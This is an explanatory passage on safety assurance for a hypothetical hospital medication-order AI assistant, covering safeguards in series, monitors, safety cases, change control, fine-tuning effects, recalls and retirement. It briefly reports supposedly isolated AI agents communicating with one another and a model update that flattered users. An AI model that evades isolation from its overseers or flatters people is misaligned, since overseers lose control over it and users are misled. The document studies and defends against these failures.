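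Accurate tests of each safeguard can still lead assessors to underestimate how many errors the whole system will miss. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 dangerous draft prescriptions, 900 contain an obvious error, such as ten times the normal dose, and 100 contain a subtle one, such as the wrong drug at a normal dose. Dose-checking software stops the 900 obvious errors and passes the 100 subtle ones, so it misses 1 in 10. Pharmacists who review all 1,000 without the software miss 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, which is also 1 in 10. When the pharmacists review only the drafts that the software passes, they miss 50 errors, whereas multiplying the separate miss rates would have predicted 10.

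The remedy is to measure the safeguards in series, in the order in which they operate:

rate of dangerous doses = (rate of dangerous drafts) × (share that the dose software passes) × (share *of those* that pharmacists approve)

This formula doesn't require independence, because the last figure comes only from drafts that got past the dose software. The pharmacists should see the software's "within range" message during the test with planted errors, because the message may make them less careful.

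If the pharmacists' miss rate is 1 in 2, the integrator can either tighten the model's limit to 1 in 5,000 or improve the dose software until it misses only 1 in 50 dangerous drafts. But better dose software would leave the pharmacists with fewer and probably harder errors to catch, so the integrator would have to measure their miss rate again.

Some errors defeat every safeguard at once. The model, the dose software and the approval screen all take the patient's weight from the same record. If someone types 82 kilograms for a child who weighs 28, the model drafts too large a dose, the software passes it as normal for the recorded weight, and the screen shows the pharmacist the same wrong weight. If such errors cause a dangerous dose in 1 order in 50,000, they alone put the system at twice the hospital's limit, however good the model is.

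Duplicating a part gives limited protection against failures with a common cause. If each of two sensors fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 flight in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects both, such as ice, both fail on about 1 flight in 10,000, or about a hundred times as often. Engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause the beta factor.

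Repeated observations have the same weakness. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, suggest that a car could compensate for errors in single camera frames by using the majority result from a series of frames. If a pedestrian detector is wrong in 20% of frames and the errors are independent, the majority of five frames is wrong only about 6% of the time. But five consecutive frames show the same pedestrian in the same conditions, such as glare, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. If every error lasted for all five frames, the majority would still be wrong 20% of the time.

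### Combining the test results

Even if every part passes its test, the integrator cannot be as confident in all the results together as in each one separately. If each of three tests has up to a 5% chance of passing a bad part by luck, the chance that at least one result is misleading could be as high as 15%. Three separate 95% bounds therefore guarantee only 85% confidence jointly, and ten would guarantee only 50%.

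To restore 95% confidence overall, the integrator can test each part at about 98.3%. To support the original limits, the model then has to process about 4,100 test orders without a dangerous error instead of 3,000, and each safeguard has to catch 39 dangerous errors in a row instead of 29. The extra testing is manageable, but the integrator has to decide on it before testing begins.

A test of the whole assistant would avoid the multiplication, but it would be far larger. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1 order in 100,000 causes a dangerous dose, the test would need about 300,000 orders without one, which the hospital would take 150 days to process. An expert would also have to check every approved order, because a dangerous dose does not always cause visible harm. At one minute per order, the checks would take 5,000 hours.

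A smaller test of the whole system can still reveal large mistakes in the calculation. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, a trial of 30,000 orders would almost certainly reveal it. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, as in the reworked example, the trial would have a 22% chance of finding nothing. Most of the evidence for a limit as low as 1 in 100,000 therefore has to come from the parts, measured in series, while the trial checks that the parts work together roughly as the integrator expects.

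### Testing the parts together

A system can fail to respond to a danger even when its parts detect it. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its sensors would therefore have passed a test of whether they could detect something in the road. But the car classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, as its sensors' classifications changed and the software switched from one sensor to another, and the tracking software never determined where she was going.

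Similar problems can arise between AI agents. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. Tests of a single agent would miss this kind of behaviour.

AMLAS requires engineers to run the integrated system through scenarios that represent real use and to compare the results with the system's safety requirements. For the medication-order assistant, the tests could proceed in stages, each closer to normal work:

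| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted scenarios | The complete software handles invented patients and planned failures, such as late records | Faults in timing and handover | Problems that nobody thought to script |
| Simulation | The software processes a month of past orders at their original pace | Queues, delays and rare combinations of inputs | How staff would have reacted |
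| Shadow use | The assistant drafts from live notes, but staff order medicines as before and never see the drafts | Faults in live connections and current data | Whether pharmacists rely on the drafts too much |
| Supervised trial | One ward uses the assistant, and a second pharmacist checks each approved order | How people use the real screen under real pressure | Very rare errors |
| Gradual expansion | More wards join after each review | Differences between wards, and problems of scale | What will happen after the next software update |

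A simulation is useful evidence only if it resembles the real setting. Hawkins and colleagues note that simulators often do not represent sensor noise well, such as the reflections that confuse a laser scanner, so a robot may behave very differently in a real room. People are even harder to simulate. If the integrator programs a simulated pharmacist to reject exactly 90% of bad drafts, the simulation will confirm the risk budget because the budget assumes the same rate.

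During the supervised trial, the first pharmacist may check less carefully, knowing that a colleague will check every order, or more carefully because someone is watching. The integrator should record the two decisions separately and measure the miss rate again after the second check ends. Such a trial can last for months. In one of AMLAS's examples, a hospital spends six months trying a system for diagnosing eye disease while its clinicians make the decisions.

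Trials on real wards also test whether the conditions of use hold. Software can use interface contracts to enforce conditions about units or missing fields, but not assumptions about how staff work. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of drugs given through a drip in intensive care. The standard procedure required a written prescription before a nurse gave a drug, but in emergencies nurses sometimes gave the drug first and the doctor wrote the prescription afterwards.

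Suppose the general wards have a similar custom. The assistant's designers might assume that the record shows every dose a patient has received, because the written procedure requires it. The model could then draft a second dose of a drug that a nurse had given ten minutes earlier. Banning the custom might leave a patient waiting for an urgent drug, so a quick way to record emergency doses would be better.

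### Run-time monitors and safe fallbacks

Tests before release cover only a sample of situations, so a run-time monitor checks the system while it is working and switches to a simpler fallback if it detects a problem. In one version, the Simplex architecture, a capable learned controller normally runs the machine, and a verified safe controller takes over when the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone whose monitor prevents an AI component from sending sudden, large changes of direction to the propellers.

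The fallback has to be safe in the conditions that trigger it. A train can often stop, but an aircraft in flight needs another way to keep flying. When the medication-order assistant stops drafting, pharmacists write the orders by hand, which is safe only if enough of them are on duty. If a change to the format of doctors' notes made the monitor reject every draft, the hospital would have 2,000 orders a day to write and only enough staff to review them. The integrator should therefore test the fallback at full load.

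A monitor is strongest when it does not depend on the component it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and ordinary guidance software can turn it back, so neither task needs AI. A self-driving car is much harder to monitor because the monitor has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. If the monitor and the driving software use the same detections, neither will react to a pedestrian missing from them.

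The medication-order assistant has hazards of both kinds. Conventional software can compare a dose with the range for the patient's recorded age and weight without interpreting the doctor's note, but it cannot tell whether the drug is the one the doctor meant. To check that, a pharmacist or another language model must read the note, and either can misread it.

Other monitors look for inputs that differ from those the model learned to handle. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that such inputs can lie inside the operational design domain (ODD) as well as outside it. For a European car that reads traffic signs, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign from enough examples because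 of how its developers set up the training.

Checking the patient's age will keep orders for babies away from the medication model. A note that uses the brand name of a newly approved drug is harder to catch, since the patient's age and weight and the note's length may all be in range. A detector for unfamiliar text might flag the name, but it would also raise false alarms. Suppose 1 note in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of ordinary notes. In a day of 2,000 orders, it would raise about 42 alerts, of which about 2 would be correct, and it would miss an unfamiliar note about every five days. Pharmacists who find that most alerts are false may start to dismiss them all.

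Even a detector that flagged every unfamiliar note would miss the model's mistakes on familiar ones. For example, the model might misplace a decimal point in an order for a common drug, and the detector would not flag the note because nothing in it is unfamiliar. Monitors that check the model's answers for mistakes have a different problem. Habli and colleagues point out that an image classifier is difficult to assess while in use because there is usually no correct answer to compare its output with.

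### The limits of testing

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot support the very high confidence that critical systems need. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without failing. Reaching even this modest assurance at aviation's strictest failure limit would take more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

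Aviation engineers can predict further ahead than testing alone would allow because they also examine how conventional software works. If that examination makes them 95% confident that the software contains no faults, *n* hours of testing without a failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more hours without one. They can then build up the evidence in steps. For example, 10,000 hours of tests may justify the first 100,000 hours of service, which then provide evidence for the next, longer period. Early passengers face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable if the initial evidence is adequate.

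They think this method fails for AI because nobody understands a learned component well enough to be confident that it has no dangerous faults. A language model almost certainly has some, so the method cannot start from 95% confidence that it has none. Their objection is weaker at the hospital's limit for the model, although they warn that a statistically valid test is demanding even at that level.

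Their own answer is to trust the AI less and rely more on simpler components that engineers can fully examine. Nuclear power stations use such protections in layers. The normal control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the others fail. Only the shutdown system must provide the very high level of assurance, but the limitation system is still worthwhile because emergency shutdowns are expensive and disruptive.

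In a self-driving car, the last protection might be a conventional emergency brake. But emergency braking cannot prevent every kind of accident, and a brake that activates too easily creates new dangers. Conventional safeguards work best when a simple rule can separate safe actions from unsafe ones. For example, a safeguard can block any drug order that exceeds the maximum dose for the patient's weight, but it is much harder to write a rule that checks whether the drug is the one the doctor intended.

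An integrator can also seek diversity by using two different models, built by different companies, and rejecting any draft on which they disagree. If each makes a dangerous error in 1 order in 10,000 and the errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 order in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but call this multiplication simplistic because some cases are difficult for every system. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi. They doubt that any test set would have included such an event.

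Two language models trained on much of the same web text may both misread the same abbreviation. The integrator can run them on the same orders and count how often they make the same dangerous error. This test would reveal a strong correlation between their failures, but it could not confirm a joint failure rate of 1 in 100 million, because that would take about 300 million orders without a joint failure.

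The remaining option is to limit how much harm the AI can do. EASA's decision to begin with less critical uses of machine learning follows this approach. The hospital could do the same by keeping drugs that can kill with a single wrong dose, such as concentrated potassium, out of the assistant's scope. This would take the pharmacists some time, but it would remove some of the worst outcomes without requiring any new claim about the model's accuracy.

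### How a safety case joins the layers

A safety case brings this evidence together by showing which claim each test supports and what that claim assumes. AMLAS provides a safety case pattern for the learned component. Its top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements the system's designers set for it, in the environment they defined. One branch of the argument covers how the developers built the component, and another covers its deployment.

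In the deployment branch, developers must show that the component still meets its requirements inside the finished system and will continue to meet them in use. They keep a log of the errors they expect in the component's inputs and outputs, then argue that the system will detect these errors and respond safely. For instance, if the medication model sometimes leaves out a unit, the log should include this error, and the case should cite the test in which the dose software rejected such a draft.

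AMLAS records as an assumption that the component's requirements are right, and leaves the safety case for the whole system to justify it. In the running example, the model's safety case could prove that the model makes at most 1 dangerous error in 1,000 orders. But if the pharmacists miss half of the errors that reach them, that limit is too loose, and the assistant is unsafe even though every claim about the model is true.

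The BIG argument, from the same University of York group, supplies the missing upper levels. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. It has four linked parts:

- **Ethics.** The benefits, the remaining risks and any loss of people's control over decisions are fairly distributed. A hospital could not justify its average error rate here if children bore nearly all the risk.
- **The system.** The complete system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both inside and outside its defined operating conditions.
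- **The model in its particular job.** This part uses AMLAS. For the assistant, it would cover the model's performance in drafting drug orders.
- **The general-purpose model.** The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, whatever the application. Most of the evidence for this has to come from the supplier.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the links between the levels with an AI system that recommends drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can harm the patient. Researchers found that their model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. They retrained the model with a penalty for recommending large changes and gave it information about the relative change in dose. It then recommended large changes in 8% of cases.

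This example traces a danger at the bedside to a particular term in the training formula. It does not show that the retrained model is safe, because 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate and the comparison used past cases. A safety case would need either a reason why the remaining large changes were acceptable or a safeguard that stopped them.

Anyone who writes a safety case using York's methods still has to choose many of the arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates that organise claims, arguments and evidence, with patterns for problems that traditional safety cases rarely face. For example, a developer may discover a model's abilities only after training it, a test may have no agreed correct answers, or an outside supplier may update the model without the system owner's control.

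When there is no agreed correct answer, the templates allow a comparative argument, which shows that the new system adds no unacceptable risk compared with the existing one. The hospital might argue that dangerous doses are no more frequent with the assistant than they were with handwritten orders. This is reasonable if the hospital measured the old rate carefully. But many existing systems were never formally approved, as Lee and colleagues note, so being no worse than one of them may be a low standard.

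A neatly structured safety case can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that regulation through safety cases works, and that a safety case can become a paper exercise. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan drew attention to this danger. A good assessor therefore looks for facts that would defeat each claim.

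For the medication-order assistant, the top claim might be: "On the general wards, for patients aged one or over whose age and weight are on record, at most 1 order in 100,000 results in a dangerous wrong dose." The integrator would make the same claim separately for children. The table sketches the next level of claims, with limits revised to allow for pharmacists missing half of the wrong drafts they see.

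| Supporting claim | Main evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis covers the important ways a dangerous dose can reach a patient | Two methods of hazard analysis, reviewed by ward staff | A local custom that nobody mentioned |
| The model drafts a dangerous dose in at most 1 order in 6,250 | About 18,700 representative orders without a dangerous draft | Wrong labels, or a change to the model |
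| The safeguards pass at most 1 in 20 of those drafts | Tests in series: the dose software passes at most 1 in 10, and pharmacists approve at most half of the rest | Test errors that differ from the model's real ones |
| All other causes produce at most 1 dangerous dose in 500,000 orders | Checks on recorded weights and software updates | A common cause that the checks miss |
| The assistant stops safely when it cannot do the job | Boundary tests and a full-load trial of handwritten orders | An unfamiliar note that the monitor accepts |
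| The claims stay true while the hospital uses the assistant | Plans for monitoring and controlling changes | New drugs, new staff or different patients |

The model and its safeguards account for 1 dangerous dose in 125,000 orders, and all other causes account for 1 in 500,000, which add up to the hospital's limit of 1 in 100,000. To claim 95% confidence in the total, the integrator would need to test the separate limits at a higher confidence level, as before.

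The claim about other causes is probably the weakest. Testing it directly would take about 1.5 million orders, or two years of the hospital's work. The hospital cannot wait that long to use the assistant, so the integrator has to rely on controls whose effect it can test more quickly. For example, scales could send each child's weight straight to the record, and the software could block an order if the weight had changed by more than 10% since the last measurement. An assessor could test both controls in an afternoon by entering wrong weights, but would still have to judge how many other common causes the integrator had overlooked.

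## Monitoring, updating and retiring an approved system

The safety case for the hypothetical medication-order assistant describes the hospital at the time of approval. A year later, the wards may use new drugs, some of the pharmacists will have left, and the model's supplier may have released new versions. The integrator has to notice when the evidence no longer applies to the system, retest whatever has changed, and eventually withdraw the assistant without delaying anyone's medicine. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a review of aviation standards and research, describes practical guidance for this stage as vague or dependent on what developers and operators decide to do.

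### What to watch

Patient injuries are a poor warning that a system has become less safe. At the hospital's limit of 1 in 100,000, a dangerous dose reaches a patient about every 50 days. If the rate doubled, about four such doses would reach patients in three months instead of two. That increase could easily be chance, and some of the doses would cause no visible harm.

The integrator can detect problems sooner by having experts check a random sample of the model's drafts, taken before the dose software or a pharmacist intervenes. This is expensive, but it is the only direct way to measure the model's error rate.

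Near misses provide evidence of errors without harm to patients. The log records one whenever the dose software blocks a dangerous draft or a pharmacist rejects it. However, if the number of dangerous drafts that pharmacists reject falls from 20 in March to 10 in April, the model may have improved, or the pharmacists may have begun to approve drafts without reading them. The integrator can find out which by planting known errors in the queue again.

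Software can also track the inputs, such as the share of orders for children, the length of the notes and the number of unfamiliar drug names. Measuring these doesn't require knowing the right dose, so the results are available the same day. Experts can use changes in them to decide where to look for mistakes, though a change does not prove that the model is making more of them.

People change how they use a system as they get used to it. Doctors may start pasting in standard phrases because the assistant handles them quickly, or ward staff may try it on patients it wasn't meant for. Tracking approval times and the share of drafts that pharmacists edit, and occasionally spending an afternoon watching people work, would reveal much of this.

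An alert is useful only if someone knows how to respond to it. Hodge and colleagues want the update strategy to define what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact, and how to fix the problem. For the assistant, the immediate action might be to stop drafting children's orders while experts investigate.

### New inputs and new answers

A model's error rate can double without any change to the model if the mix of patients changes. In the risk budget, all the dangerous errors were in children's orders, which made up 5% of all orders. If the hospital opens another children's ward and that share rises to 10%, the overall rate goes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The National Academies describe the same problem in medical imaging, where a system trained at a university hospital is moved to a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

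This is a covariate shift. In Hodge and colleagues' notation, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the relationship between an input *x* and its right answer *y*, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. The old test orders still have correct labels, so the integrator can reweight them for the new mix of patients and collect more orders of the kinds that have become common.

In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. In January 2013, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cut the recommended dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women from 10 milligrams to 5, because many still had enough of it in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. The patients and their notes had not changed, but a model trained on older prescriptions would have kept drafting 10 milligrams, and a test based on those prescriptions would have marked that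 dose correct.

A monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect a concept shift, and error counts will also miss it if the experts judge errors against an old dosing table. Training on more past orders would make the problem worse. Somebody has to follow drug alerts and clinical guidelines, then correct the labels, the dose software and the experts' reference tables together.

The minimum standard can also go out of date. The hospital based its limit partly on how often patients received dangerous doses before it had the assistant. If other hospitals later use better conventional software to reduce dangerous doses to a tenth of that rate, an assistant that still meets the old limit would be a poor choice.

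### Detecting a doubled error rate

Suppose experts check 500 randomly chosen drafts a day, a quarter of the hospital's orders. At one minute each, the checks take a little over eight hours a day. In a 30-day month they check 15,000 drafts. At the original limit of 1 dangerous draft in 1,000, they should find about 15 dangerous drafts. If that rate doubles, they should find about 30.

The count will vary by chance, so the integrator needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If errors occur independently and the expected number is *λ*, the probability of finding exactly *k* in a month is approximately:

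e<sup>−*λ*</sup> *λ*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

Adding up the probabilities for 23 errors or more gives the chance of an alarm at that threshold:

| True rate of dangerous drafts | Expected errors in a month | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 667 | 22.5 | 49% |
| 1 in 500 | 30 | 92% |

The alarm would miss a doubling two months in a row less than 1% of the time. In a year when nothing was wrong, it would have about a one in three chance of going off at least once. Lowering the threshold to 20 errors would catch 98% of doublings in the first month but raise a false alarm in about 12% of months.

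The test is much weaker at the stricter limit of 1 in 6,250, which the integrator adopted because pharmacists missed half of the dangerous drafts they saw. At that rate, the experts would expect only 2.4 errors a month, or 4.8 after a doubling. An alarm set at 6 errors would go off falsely in about 4% of months and would catch a doubling in a given month only 35% of the time. If experts checked all 2,000 orders a day and set the alarm at 16 errors, they would catch a doubling about 80% of the time, but this would take four times the work. A decline can therefore go unnoticed for longer when the model has to be safer, so the hospital has to control changes more tightly before they reach the wards.

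A single total can also hide danger to a small group. Suppose the error rate starts at 1 in 1,000 for everyone, then rises tenfold for children. The expected monthly total rises from 15 to about 22, and the alarm at 23 would sound in only about 40% of months. A separate alarm at 3 errors in children's orders would detect the same rise in 98% of months, and would sound falsely in about 4% of months without a rise.

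### A procedure for changes

Some changes come from the integrator, some from the hospital and some from the model's supplier. The same four steps can deal with all of them:

1. Record the exact version of everything that affects a draft, including the model, its instructions, the filters, the dose software and the drug list.
2. Sort the change by what it could affect, not by how much work it took. One new sentence in the system prompt can alter every draft.
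3. Go through the safety case and decide which evidence still describes the changed system.
4. Repeat the other tests, and compare the results with the version that was originally approved as well as the latest one.

The table applies the third step to six changes.

| Change | Evidence lost | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | Checks on the dataset, proof that it does not overlap with the test orders, and all the model's test results | Tests of the dose software |
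| Fine-tuning on the hospital's orders | The supplier's safety tests and the integrator's measured error rate | Records of the original training data |
| Compression | Error rate, accuracy of confidence scores and behaviour on rare cases | Records of the training data |
| New system prompt | Error rate, format of the drafts and resistance to hidden instructions | The supplier's tests of dangerous capabilities, if they covered many different prompts |
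| New tool | Hazard analysis, permission tests and whole-system trials | Dose software tests, if its inputs are unchanged |
| Supplier's model update | Nearly everything about the model | Tests of the dose software and the manual fallback |

A new model can also change which errors reach the pharmacists, so the integrator would have to measure their miss rate again even though nothing in the pharmacy had changed.

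### What fine-tuning and compression can alter

Fine-tuning by a customer often weakens a model's safety training, even when the examples are harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven chat models, mostly with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, weakened refusal of harmful requests in all 21 runs. Compliance with those requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points.

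Fine-tuning on data for a narrow task, such as school mathematics, usually changed harmful compliance by only a few points, but in one model the mathematics data raised it by 23 to 35 points. Results also varied with the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples: runs with the same model and data differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. An integrator that fine-tunes a model twice with the same recipe therefore has to test both results.

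Medical fine-tuning is closer to the running example, and the evidence on it is mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on medical exam questions substantially weakened refusal in a model with 8 billion parameters, though the paper is promoting its own method for preventing this. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers five families of medical models. Safety improved in one and fell in three, and in the fifth the effect depended on model size. The format of the training examples may also matter, since drug orders are full of lists and numbers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats damaged safety most.

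Most of these studies measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it gets doses right. They show that training for one purpose can unintentionally change other behaviour, in a direction that is hard to predict. They do not show that fine-tuning would make the assistant draft more orders with overdoses, and fine-tuning on good orders might well reduce the number.

Compression has a similar problem, which average scores can hide. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an experiment in which quantization switched 5 to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong, but overall accuracy fell by less than 2% because the new errors and new correct answers largely cancelled out. It also cites an experiment on 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased.

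Suppose compression switched 5% of the assistant's drafts in this way, half in each direction. The average score would stay the same, but each day 50 of the hospital's 2,000 orders would contain an error that the old version would not have made. The integrator should therefore compare the two versions order by order and have experts review each difference.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compressing a model by quantization usually reduces safety but can also strengthen refusal. Pruning, which removes some of the weights, can cause a sudden decline in safety. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a sharp change in safety behaviour between 30% and 50% of weights removed, so a good result at 30% would not have predicted the result at 50%. Quantization to 4 bits preserved refusals better than pruning did.

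### Modified aircraft

Aircraft stay in service for decades and get new engines, seats and electronics. Under the US rules in the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, a company that holds an aircraft's type certificate can either amend it for a major change or apply for a supplemental type certificate. Anyone else must apply for a supplemental certificate. If the change is extensive enough, the aircraft needs a new type certificate.

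A supplemental type certificate covers both a modification and how it affects the original design, according to the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*. A new antenna, for example, might pass every test by itself but disturb the airflow over the tail. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency reworded its rule in 2012 so that applicants must show compliance for "the change and areas affected by the change", not for the whole aircraft.

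The FAA's guidance *AC 21.101-1B* (2016) divides design changes into three classes. A substantial change makes most of the old evidence inapplicable and requires a new type certificate. A significant change must meet the latest safety rules, with some exceptions. Other changes can usually remain under the older rules. A change is significant if, for example, it invalidates the assumptions used for certification, as when a land-based aeroplane is converted into a seaplane. This test of assumptions is probably the most useful one for AI, because it depends on the safety argument rather than the size of the edit.

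Affected areas can include parts that nobody has changed. In one of the FAA's examples, adding a fuel tank changes how fuel moves, so the existing tanks may need new evidence. Applicants must also add up related changes. If an aircraft has already gained 4% and then 3% in weight without an update to its certification rules, the agency treats a further 5% as an increase of about 12%.

An AI integrator needs the same bookkeeping. If each of five prompt edits raised the assistant's error rate by 10%, together they would raise it by 61%. A month of expert checks could not reliably detect the increase from a single edit, because the average number of errors found would rise only from 15 to 16.5.

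The list of affected areas is the weak point. The review of the 737 MAX found that this approach had not adequately covered the combined effect of many changes, and Congress later required the FAA to re-examine it. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) recommended a standard method in which applicants identify affected areas repeatedly as the design develops and check that the list is complete. It also recommended comparing the finished product with a defined reference design when deciding whether it needs a new type certificate. The FAA has not yet turned these recommendations into rules.

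Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat modified AI models in a similar way, with little or no oversight of minor updates and a full evaluation of major ones. They also point to medicines, where European manufacturers can make minor changes with a notification but need approval for major ones. It is difficult to decide which updates to AI models are minor and which are major. Computing power is easy to measure, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that limits based on it would miss a small amount of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards.

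### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA lets the manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes later without applying again. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not binding.

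The three parts of a plan describe each proposed change, set out how the manufacturer will make and test it, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer must set the pass marks before it has any results. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the device unchanged.

The FDA's examples of suitable changes include retraining a model to perform better on the same kind of input, supporting another make of camera, and improving performance for a group of patients within the approved use. The device must keep its intended use and, normally, the same stated conditions and patients. Plans can include automatic updates, but the agency considers these more complex and recommends discussing them first.

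In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, an intensive-care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer can release the retrained model if it reduces false alarms without losing sensitivity beyond the agreed margin. If the model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

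The manufacturer must also carry out a permitted change in the way its plan describes. In another case, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan permits, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The company needs a new application, because releasing a device that departs from its plan would generally break US law.

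The guidance also calls for testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version, which prevents a slow decline in performance. If each update only had to stay within one percentage point of the last version's sensitivity, ten updates could reduce it from 95% to 85% without failing a test.

If regulators treated the medication-order assistant as a medical device, its plan could include retraining on recent orders, with separate pass marks for children. Extending the assistant to babies would probably need a new application. An unspecified update from the model's supplier would fit poorly in the plan, because the FDA wants a small number of specific changes and the integrator would not know what the supplier had altered. The integrator could try to define the change by its tests, but if the plan let any model replace any other on that basis, the integrator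 would almost be asking the FDA to approve the test rather than the device.

### Incidents, recalls and rollback

US manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. This works well for a pump that sticks, but a model that drafts a dangerous dose in 1 order in 1,000 would do so twice a day in this hospital while staying within its original limit. If every such error were reported, a regulator would soon have more reports than it could read. Reports of changes in the error rate, or of a new kind of error, would be more useful. Each report should give the software versions, the input, the draft, and which safeguard stopped the error or failed to.

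Reporting a fault at one hospital can help others because many integrators may use the same model. A supplier that learns of a fault from one customer can warn the rest, much as an airworthiness directive reaches every operator of a faulty part. Staff must also be willing to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, on the principle that pilots will describe a near miss more readily to an agency that does not punish them.

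When a product already in use has a fault, the manufacturer may have to recall it. For driving software, a recall can be an update sent over the internet. In December 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because their software could let them pass a stopped school bus. It had already updated the fleet's software in November. School officials in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, and said five happened after Waymo told them it had updated the software. US accident investigators opened their own inquiry in January 2026.

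Waymo could change every car within days, faster than any garage could. But the Austin incidents show that installing an update does not prove that it works. The school district had cameras on its buses, so it could check the result independently. A fast update system can also spread a new fault to every vehicle at once, which is a good reason to update a few vehicles first.

A recall of the medication-order assistant would also have to reach patients. If a faulty version ran for nine days, it would have drafted about 18,000 orders, including 900 for children. Staff could find and recheck them only if the log recorded which version drafted each one.

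The quickest remedy for a bad update is often a rollback, which restores the previous version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. Results from the company's tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. OpenAI restored an earlier version within days.

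The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning devices to a previous version. The integrator should set these criteria before release. For example, it could decide to restore the old model if experts find three dangerous draft orders for children in a month. It should also rehearse the rollback, because the old model may not work with the new drug list or the supplier may have switched it off. The old model may also contain the security flaw that the update was meant to fix. If no safe version is available, the pharmacists have to write the orders by hand.

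### Retirement

A supplier may withdraw a model long before its customers are ready. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after many users complained. A hospital that relied on a withdrawn model would have more at stake than those users did.

Suppose the supplier gives 60 days' notice. To support the limit of 1 dangerous draft in 6,250, the integrator needs about 18,700 test orders without a dangerous error. At one minute per order, one expert would take 39 working days, or nearly eight weeks, to check them. That leaves almost no time to fix problems, measure the pharmacists' miss rate again or run a trial on a ward. The contract should therefore guarantee much longer notice, and the integrator should test a possible replacement well before it needs one.

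Other systems may also depend on the assistant. The hospital's stock software might use the drafts to predict which drugs to buy, and everyone may forget this until the hospital runs out of them. European food law requires each business to know who supplied a product and which businesses received it. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI regulators could similarly require companies that modify a model to record the original and their changes. A supplier with such records could warn everyone affected before it switched the model off.

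The pharmacists will also be out of practice. After three years of approving drafts, some will rarely have written a complicated order themselves, and new staff may never have written one. Regular days without the assistant would keep them in practice and test the manual fallback.

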